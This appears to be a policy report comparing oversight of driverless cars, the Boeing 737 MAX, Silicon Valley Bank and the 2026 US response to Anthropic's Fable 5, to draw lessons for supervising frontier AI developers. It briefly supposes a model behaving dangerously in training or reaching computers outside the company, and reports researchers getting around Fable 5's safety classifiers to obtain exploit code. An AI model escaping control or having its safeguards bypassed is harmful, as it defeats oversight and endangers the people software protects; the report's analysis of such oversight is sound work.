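The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get A Revised Regulatory Load*, 2025) and adopted them on 28 April 2026. The new rules introduced the safety case and the minimum mileage for each stage. Before that, companies had to summarise their testing and certify that they were satisfied with the results. The rules also allowed heavy driverless trucks, which need 500,000 miles of testing at each stage. The utilities commission's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change (Inside Global Tech).

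Companies now have to report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic, along with the miles they drive. The mileage lets officials calculate how often problems occur. The DMV can also demand details of a particular incident, including video, the software version and a list of similar incidents. It can do so after a tip from another agency or the public. If a company fails to respond in time or gives misleading information, the DMV can suspend its permit.

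After a collision, the DMV can require sensor data and camera footage, but the rule specifically mentions only the 30 seconds before impact. The footage missing in the 2023 Cruise case showed what happened after impact. The DMV's broader power to demand information would cover such footage, but officials have to think of asking for it. They could solve this by always requesting the recording until someone removes the car from the scene.

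Since July 2026, police officers have been able to write a formal notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. If an officer stops the car, the notice goes to the company, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. If the officer does not stop the car, the officer also sends a copy directly to the DMV. The notices give the DMV some information that companies have not selected.

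The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also announced that the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, the speed of its cars, and where and in what weather they operate, or order the company to put safety drivers back in them. These powers are useful because officials may hesitate to shut down a whole service over a moderate problem. Emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and companies must pass the instruction to their fleets within two minutes.

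The DMV can no longer suspend a permit immediately just because it judges the cars unsafe for the public, as it could in 2023. It now has to find an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone will suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury will get worse, before an investigation can finish. Otherwise it must usually give 30 days' notice. But misrepresenting safety information is still a separate ground for immediate suspension, so a company that hid the fact that its car had dragged someone could have its permit suspended that day, even if it had already fixed the software.

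### How frontier models differ

A driverless car can injure only the people near it, so the DMV can reduce the danger by keeping cars to certain streets and hours. Developers can similarly limit the danger from a finished model by releasing it only to trusted partners. Training runs have no equivalent restriction, because harm could spread far from the training site if someone stole the model's weights or the model gained access to computers outside the company.

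California's staged permits also rely on the assumption that a good record at one stage helps predict safety at the next. This is fairly reasonable for cars, because a car that has driven safely on some streets will meet similar situations on others. It is less reasonable for frontier models, because a developer's clean record with smaller models would not cover the new abilities of a larger one.

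The greatest difference is that omissions could be harder for a supervisor of AI development to discover. If a model behaved dangerously during training, there might be no victim, witness or journalist, and no second agency with a different account. The developer could hold the only record. A supervisor that relied on the developer's summary might never learn what the summary left out, whereas the DMV found out about the dragging within days.

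The rule against misrepresentation would still be worth copying. Officials who could not prove that a model was dangerous might be able to prove that its developer had withheld a test result, and a licence could make that enough reason to stop the training. They would need more to go on than the developer's summary. California requires driverless cars to store their sensor data from before a collision in a form nobody can edit, and companies must keep it for three years. A training licence could likewise require developers to preserve complete logs and test results, so that inspectors could check the developer's statements against them. These records would be much harder to interpret than Cruise's full video, which clearly showed the car dragging someone.

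## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design, but under a system of delegated certification, Boeing employees carry out many of the official checks on the company's planes. In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of a Boeing jet it had first certified in 1967. Two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Key FAA engineers did not fully understand this software.

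### How delegation works and why it grew

The FAA has delegated checks for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, many of them employees of the manufacturers, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that authorises whole companies instead. Boeing came to appoint and manage about 1,500 of its own employees as the FAA's representatives, and company managers passed information between them and the agency.

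The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff investigated the crashes, explains that delegation grew as aircraft became more complex. The FAA has limited staff, and a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. Boeing also pays its representatives' salaries, so the FAA does not have to fund their work. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

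The FAA still issues the certificate and oversees the representatives, and it was supposed to review new or safety-critical designs itself. Its test pilots flew the MAX, and another of its offices decided how much training airline pilots would need. But the FAA delegated more of the detailed work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans. That rose to 79 of 91 by November 2016 and to all of them by March 2017, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, which describes an official timeline of the project.

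### How the software became more dangerous

Boeing added the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements in tight turns at high speed. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. In 2016, test flights showed that the plane also handled unacceptably near a stall, when the wings lose lift, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further.

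MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could force the nose down during normal flight. In one analysis, Boeing recognised that a sensor failure could be catastrophic, but judged the risk acceptable because it considered such a failure extremely unlikely.

A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities questioned how Boeing had calculated the risk from MCAS. Boeing classed a certain MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the plane would be in a particular range of flight conditions. The system could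 then meet the limit with a much higher failure rate:

*P*(failure) × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000, so *P*(failure) ≤ 1/10,000

The panel considered this use of the one-in-1,000 figure non-standard because the figure was meant for choosing flight tests. The discount looks especially doubtful for a false sensor reading, which triggered MCAS soon after an ordinary take-off in both crashes.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to notice a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time, which pilots could easily overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The panel found no studies supporting the guidance, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they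 expected a problem. One of Boeing's own test pilots needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

MCAS could also activate again after pilots had corrected it. On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The same plane had survived a similar fault the day before because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

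### Why the FAA missed the danger

Accounts of the MAX often treat three separate failures as one. Boeing withheld information, the FAA's offices did not combine what they knew, and many of those checking the design lacked the expertise or independence to challenge it.

Boeing began playing down MCAS as early as June 2013, when its staff decided at a meeting to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They feared that a "new function" would mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee representing the FAA approved this. Boeing later told the House committee that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the same record shows that the team meant to use it only internally. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing did not update the certification plans or submit its revised hazard assessments. It also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out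 of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed believed that the software still worked as originally designed.

Boeing employees could sometimes withhold information from the FAA without breaking a rule. Several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the ten-second test, but no specific rule required them to report it. In 2016, another representative asked about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments, decided that the behaviour violated no real requirement, and did not tell the FAA about the concern.

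The FAA's test pilots had heard about the redesign of MCAS because it affected the flights they were testing, but they did not tell the engineers assessing the system's safety or the office responsible for pilot training. One engineer who reviewed the safety assessment recommended delegating oversight of MCAS to Boeing without knowing that the system had become more powerful. The FAA had originally kept the safety documents for MCAS, so the delegation removed the agency's own check after the redesign had made that check more important.

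The documents made the problem harder to see because many were revisions of files for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. The rules for updated aircraft required Boeing to show that the parts it had changed, and the areas those changes affected, met current standards, but not to analyse every interaction across the plane. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded a special review. Those staff might then have noticed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it rests on the fact that Boeing was using the stabiliser in a way regulators had not anticipated when they wrote the rules.

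Even with a complete file, the FAA might have struggled to assess MCAS. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and only two technical staff for each type of aircraft. Some of them were new to the work. The agency also had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, who would have been most likely to question the four-second assumption. Since that assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, a reviewer who only checked Boeing's work against the guidance would have accepted it.

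Boeing's representatives had more expertise but less independence. They had to try to resolve problems inside the company before contacting the FAA, and then submit a summary of any conversation with the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would.

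The FAA had evidence of this problem before it approved the MAX. It had investigated and found Boeing employees promoting the company's interests when they were supposed to represent the agency. In a 2015 settlement, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed to reforms, and it faced up to $24 million in further penalties if it failed to carry them out. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. By June 2019 the company had reportedly missed some of its obligations, but the FAA had not imposed the further penalties.

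The House committee describes the FAA's relationship with Boeing as regulatory capture. It found that senior FAA officials had overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, including lightning protection on the 787. In a later FAA survey, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. The results may overrepresent unhappy employees, because only a quarter of the staff surveyed across the wider safety organisation replied, but they fit the committee's other evidence.

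After the Lion Air crash, the FAA took nine days to order new instructions for pilots. Its engineers first saw a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, when the agency began its own detailed analysis. The FAA let the MAX keep flying until 13 March, three days after the second crash, although it had the power to ground the plane earlier.

### What the FAA and Congress changed

The FAA could not have solved these problems just by enforcing its procedures more strictly. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, concluded that the agency and Boeing had followed the established process. The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* made 14 recommendations, two of which are still listed as open. One of those two is to update the rule on changed aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology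 in old designs.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020, allows larger fines for companies that put undue pressure on the FAA's representatives, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The same article describes a $1.21 million settlement with Boeing over such pressure. The Act also required an expert review of delegation. The FAA accepted all 53 of the review panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to the agency's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

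The evidence on whether oversight improved is mixed. A report by Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the MAX's recertification. These tests were supposed to check the kind of assumption that had proved wrong in the crashes. After a door panel came off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production and placed inspectors in the factory. But that October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) still found the agency's processes ineffective.

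The FAA also took back Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual finished plane is safe to operate. It did so for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) returned part of this power, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and it restored Boeing's power for all MAX and 787 planes from 20 July 2026.

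Alternating weeks gave the FAA a much better comparison than a before-and-after study would have, because the FAA and Boeing checked similar planes from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so they may have been more careful than usual. The trial also covered only finished planes, so it could not show whether Boeing's engineers would now report a dangerous design, which they failed to do with MCAS.

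### Whether an agency could do without delegation

Commercial flying became extremely safe under delegation. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. Worldwide, there was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. These figures do not show how much delegation contributed, since pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also improve safety. The American figure excludes the two MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying those planes.

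Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, and it is hard to see how the FAA could stop. Replacing Boeing's 1,500 representatives one for one would take more than 30 times as many people as the FAA had in its Boeing office. Many would have to come from Boeing, and their knowledge of its newest designs would go out of date after they left. An official review in January 2020 called the certification system effective and recommended keeping delegation, as Claims Journal reported. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed closely involved, which it had failed to do with MCAS.

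### Delegated testing of AI models

Frontier developers already test their own models, and a supervisor short of staff might accept those tests as official checks. This would be riskier than delegation in aviation, because the FAA's programme was meant for well-understood designs that engineers could check against detailed requirements, while a new frontier model may have abilities that no existing test covers. A supervisor could reasonably let developers repeat established tests, but it should examine new and dangerous abilities itself, even when a release date is close.

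The developer's testers would need some independence from their managers. The supervisor could approve their appointment, speak to them without going through the company, and protect them from retaliation. The testers should also be required to report any sign of serious danger, even if no rule required the test that revealed it. Otherwise, a developer could keep an alarming result to itself, as Boeing did with the ten-second simulator test.

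One official should be responsible for understanding the whole model, and the supervisor should review its earlier decisions about which tests to delegate whenever the model undergoes a major change. The FAA's trial of alternating weeks would be hard to copy, because Boeing builds many nearly identical planes while a developer releases a few models that differ from one another. The supervisor could instead repeat some of the developer's tests without warning, if it had enough engineers and computers to run them.

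## Bank examiners and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners at the largest American banks read internal risk reports, meet managers regularly and can order changes, whereas the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it about MCAS. This access did not prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023. By then, examiners at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, had found many of SVB's weaknesses and had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement requiring the bank to correct them.

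### How the Fed supervises large banks

The Federal Reserve watches the eight largest American banking groups most closely. They held $16.7 trillion at the end of 2025, according to its *Supervisory Developments*. In 2014 the Fed had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of them. A team that follows only one bank gets to know its managers, its systems and how it takes risks in a way that an inspector who visited once a year could not.

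The largest banks send internal figures, some daily, to the examiners assigned to them, and the examiners meet people ranging from directors to specialists in a single line of business. The Federal Reserve calls this continuous monitoring. It also examines particular subjects at greater length, such as liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay out the money its customers ask for. In a "horizontal" examination, staff study the same subject at several banks, which helps them notice when one is unusually weak.

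The Fed rates each large bank about once a year and keeps the ratings confidential, partly because publishing a bad one could frighten depositors. If examiners find a problem, they can take increasingly serious steps, most of which the public never sees.

| Step | What it means | Public? | SVB in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Examiners point out a shortcoming, but the bank need not act | No | Early warnings about interest rates |
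| Matter requiring attention | The bank must correct a deficiency | No | 19 open |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The bank must correct a more serious deficiency as a priority | No | 12 open |
| Lower rating | The bank may face limits on expansion | No | First downgrade in August 2022 |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank agrees to a plan of corrections | No | Still in draft |
| Formal enforcement action | The bank is under a legally binding order or agreement | Usually | Not reached |

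The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by basing inspectors inside nuclear plants, traditionally at least two at each site. Its regulations have required operators to give inspectors the same immediate access as plant employees and not to announce their arrival. Being on site helps because inspectors can watch equipment and operators at work, while a bank's risks mostly appear in records that examiners can read anywhere. But resident inspectors do not guarantee that the regulator will act. In late 2001 the commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, then let it run until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the reactor lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

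### What examiners knew about SVB

SVB served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money, most of it above the federal insurance limit, and it put much of this money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed SVB that day.

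The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review reports that SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. The oldest dated from June 2019. Only seven concerned the risks that brought down the bank, six on liquidity and one on interest rates. Many of the others dealt with computer security and data. According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), examiners had neither prioritised their findings nor aimed them at these financial risks. The list supports that criticism, since a bank with 31 problems to fix may not start with the most dangerous.

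Until 2021, the main problem was that examiners did not understand SVB. The bank had less than $100 billion in assets, so the Fed assigned it only about eight people, and examinations used staff accustomed to smaller, simpler banks. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, even though the bank was growing quickly. A standard measure counted large uninsured accounts as core deposits, which made the bank's funding look stable. Examiners gave SVB the top rating for liquidity every year from 2017 to 2021.

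A larger and more experienced team took over in 2021. The Fed approved 20 posts, and the team had 15 full-time staff in December 2022. In its first liquidity examination, the team identified basic weaknesses that the previous team had missed, and it issued six findings in November 2021. It also considered lowering SVB's governance rating, but decided with colleagues that they needed more evidence. In May 2022 they told SVB that its board, risk management and internal audit had serious weaknesses. They lowered the rating in August, nine months after first considering it.

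From July 2022, SVB also repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. This violated the Fed's rules, and the April 2023 review concluded that examiners should have demanded immediate action. Instead, they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational".

On 1 December 2022 the team warned senior officials that liquidity was SVB's greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and if SVB had to sell bonds to cover withdrawals, it would turn its paper losses into real ones. In February 2023 a briefing for the Fed's board listed SVB as a large bank with significant safety risks. The memorandum of understanding was still a draft when the bank failed.

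It is uncertain whether the memorandum would have saved SVB, because it dealt mainly with management and controls, and better management could not have replaced tens of billions of dollars in a few weeks. Stronger action in mid-2022 might have helped more. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, which covers the bank and its parent company, suggests that supervisors could have sought an enforcement action in May 2022 to limit SVB's risks while it improved its management. SVB increased its risks that year by removing its protection against rising interest rates to support short-term profits.

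### Why the examiners waited

Too many people had to agree before examiners could act. The San Francisco Fed supervised SVB, but its staff normally sought agreement from Fed staff in Washington before changing a rating, and they needed Washington's approval for enforcement against a bank of this size. Lawyers and the California regulator also reviewed the draft enforcement memorandum. The Washington staff also graded the San Francisco Fed's work, which gave its examiners a reason to defer to them. In 2022, the Washington staff gave its supervision of large banks the highest grade, "Strong".

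Examiners also believed they had to prove their case before acting. In interviews for the review, they described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence than in the past, although no written policy required this. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum about its information technology, but dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

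A downgrade was harder because the previous team had rated SVB "satisfactory" only months earlier. Staff also took some reassurance about the bank's weak management from its good profits. This was a mistake, because a bank that takes large risks often earns more until something goes wrong.

The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that Fed staff wrote the review quickly and with hindsight. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) agrees with the review that supervision had not kept up with the bank. But the law firm Davis Polk points out that the inspector general criticised the examiners more than the review did and did not blame a less assertive culture. This difference matters for reform because training examiners will not solve the problem if their leaders discouraged them from acting.

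In September 2026 the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced the first findings of an outside review (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). The review concluded that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the risks a year before the collapse, according to Risk.net's *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the review has so far mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews. Some observers doubt its neutrality, and one predicted in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* that it would support changes Bowman already wanted.

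### Evidence of capture

Outsiders can't easily tell a cautious supervisor from a captured one. The Fed's review found no unethical behaviour by SVB's supervisors. SVB's chief executive sat on the San Francisco Fed's board until the bank failed, although directors of the regional Feds have no role in supervising banks.

The New York Fed, which supervises several Wall Street banks, has faced more direct criticism. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to examine its work. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, after about seven months. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that criticised Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this,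 and a judge ruled that the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her complaint.

Segarra had secretly recorded meetings, and journalists published extracts in 2014. In one, a colleague worried that challenging Goldman too strongly might make it disclose less in future. The concern was reasonable, because examiners learn more from a bank that cooperates. But an examiner who avoids confrontation to protect this access may become unwilling to act on what the bank discloses.

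Research on the "revolving door", officials moving to jobs in the industry, gives little support to the simplest theory of corruption, that examiners trade leniency for jobs. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more examiners left when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect under that theory. This suggests that banks wanted people who understood the rules.

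Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared federal and state examiners who, by policy, take turns examining the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, but the economists linked this leniency to concern for local economies and, to some extent, to fewer resources, and found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. Neither study rules out a subtler kind of capture, in which examiners come to see risks as bankers do.

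### Remedies for capture

Agencies can move examiners between banks before they become too close to one. Wills recommends doing this at least every five years. At SVB, a new team found weaknesses that the old one had missed, but it needed months to learn about the bank.

An agency can also invite outside reviewers or assign a separate team to challenge its examiners. The team should question examiners when they fail to act as well as when they criticise a firm. At SVB, colleagues questioned whether the evidence justified a downgrade, but apparently nobody had the job of asking why a bank with so many findings still had satisfactory ratings.

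Many supervisors charge fees to the banks they oversee, much as the FDA charges drug companies. Such fees can make capture worse if a bank can choose its regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees, attracted the mortgage lender Countrywide from another regulator in 2007. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis. An AI supervisor could avoid this problem if developers had no other supervisor to choose.

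### Changes to American bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

Under Bowman, the Fed has made it harder for examiners to issue formal criticism. In October 2025 it adopted new principles, which industry groups praised and Bowman's predecessor criticised (Sweet, 2025). In the current version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) tell staff to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork. To issue a finding on safety grounds, staff must show that a deficiency has seriously harmed the bank's finances or, if uncorrected, would create a "significant probability of significant harm". Enforcement for unsafe practices must meet a higher standard, an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm.

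Horizontal reviews of large banks now need a senior official's approval. If a bank's internal auditors are effective and confirm that it has fixed a problem, examiners should rely on them and close the finding promptly. The Fed has closed or downgraded some existing findings that did not meet the new standard.

Bowman also planned to cut the supervision division's staff by roughly 30 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025). In October 2026 the Fed announced plans to organise supervision into five regions and raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026). A letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee website cites a press report that supervisors sidelined some examiners after banks complained to her. If the report is accurate,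 other examiners have a strong reason to avoid upsetting banks.

The new principles address a real fault in the supervision of SVB, where many findings had little to do with the bank's financial weaknesses. They also count a loss as significant harm if it leaves a bank less than well capitalised when its assets are measured at fair value. SVB's bond losses would almost certainly have met this test in late 2022. But examiners said they had delayed partly because of the burden of proof, and the principles increase that burden. Some of the clearest early warnings also concerned SVB's management. An examiner who found weak internal audit today might struggle to show that it would probably cause serious financial harm.

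### Whether AI developers should have dedicated examiners

Advocates of similar supervision for frontier AI developers argue that the conditions that justify its cost in banking and nuclear power also apply to these companies. Their models are complex and poorly understood even by the developers, so an official would need long experience with one company to judge its work. Inspections timed around product launches would also miss dangers that develop quickly during internal deployment.

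A serious AI accident could cost at least as much as a bank failure or a nuclear accident, so a permanent team is worth paying for. The number of teams would be manageable, since only about three to six American companies work at the frontier. By comparison, eight banking groups are under the Fed's closest supervision, and there are 54 nuclear power plants. If many more companies learned to build dangerous models cheaply, the government might have to reserve dedicated teams for the largest.

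Such a team could begin by examining how the developer manages risk, using the evidence its safety staff rely on, such as test results and records of a model's reasoning. It could then repeat any evaluation with a surprising result. Examiners could study the model's weights at the company's offices, so that the government would not hold another copy that could be stolen. Wills has worked out the legal powers this supervision would need.

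The advocates concede that frontier AI lacks the agreed risk measures that banks and reactors have. A bank can calculate its "value at risk", such as the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Nuclear engineers estimate "core damage frequency", the expected number of accidents that badly damage the fuel per year of operation. The advocates think the lack of such measures for AI strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules.

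They are right about fixed rules, but the lack of measures would also make it harder for examiners to act. SVB's examiners hesitated even though they could point to failed liquidity tests and falling bond prices. An AI examiner might have only a few examples of worrying behaviour, which the developer could explain in several ways.

Legislators could reduce this hesitation by making some consequences automatic. Since 1991, American regulators have had to restrict banks whose capital falls below set levels. Legislators could similarly require a developer to pause if its model failed a test agreed in advance. Examiners would then have to justify lifting the pause rather than imposing it. They would still have to look for dangers the test missed. SVB, for example, never triggered the capital rules because its official capital figures left out most of the losses on its bonds.

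## The American government's control of frontier model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline, about a day after it heard of a possible fault in the safeguards of one of them. By comparison, Federal Reserve examiners spent more than seven months preparing an agreement with Silicon Valley Bank and never finished it. No American law requires a licence to release an AI model. Ten days before the government acted, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing such models.

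### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order of 2 June responded to models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic had announced one such model, Mythos, in April and given it only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities.

Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmarking process to test what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that specialises in communications and codes, decides which models qualify. The director must consult other officials but does not need their agreement.

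The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether a model still under development met the threshold. It could also give the government access to a covered model before other organisations received it. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences.

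Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to the trusted partners. This is often described as a 30-day review before public release, which the order does not provide for. If a developer planned to give a model to power companies and hospitals on 31 March, officials could have it from 1 March, but the order does not specify when or whether the public would get it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticises the press for missing this, and warns that a small circle of partners could keep privileged access indefinitely. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer less. Officials had reportedly planned on 90 days before the industry objected.

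Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The clause applies only to section 3, so it does not stop agencies from using powers they have under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the threshold is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. Developers also don't need approval to start a training run.

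### How Anthropic's models went offline and came back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

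On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, called administration officials. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

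The two sides disagree about what happened in the next few hours. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had given the company 90 minutes to take the model down without providing any details, and that it never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

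At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night.

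| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small group of partners has access | The public has access |
| 12 June | Licence needed for foreign nationals; Anthropic withdraws it from everyone | Licence needed for foreign nationals; Anthropic withdraws it from everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of US organisations and their foreign staff, and Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
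| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | A set of US organisations has access | The public has access |

During those weeks Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in more than 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon had found, but that it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that good, it is less clear why the government required the new classifier before restoring access.

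### Whether officials were right to act so quickly

Officials had a warning from a company with the expertise to assess the model, and Fable 5 shared an underlying model with the strongest hacking tool then available. If the fault was serious, criminals or foreign spies could have used it while officials investigated. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further concern that China might copy the model by training another one on its answers. Taking a model offline is also easier to reverse than a successful attack on a hospital or power grid. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company, a remark also reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

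Frances Kelsey also acted without proof when she held up approval of thalidomide, but she was keeping a new drug off the American market. Lutnick removed a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people were already using. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems also lost access to it for two weeks or more.

Later evidence suggests that the fault was minor. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts broadly supported it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response was far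 out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Officials may still have been reasonable on 12 June, before the two weeks of testing. However, Anthropic told them that day that other models could do the same things, and they could have checked this fairly quickly by giving the same tasks to a model already on sale.

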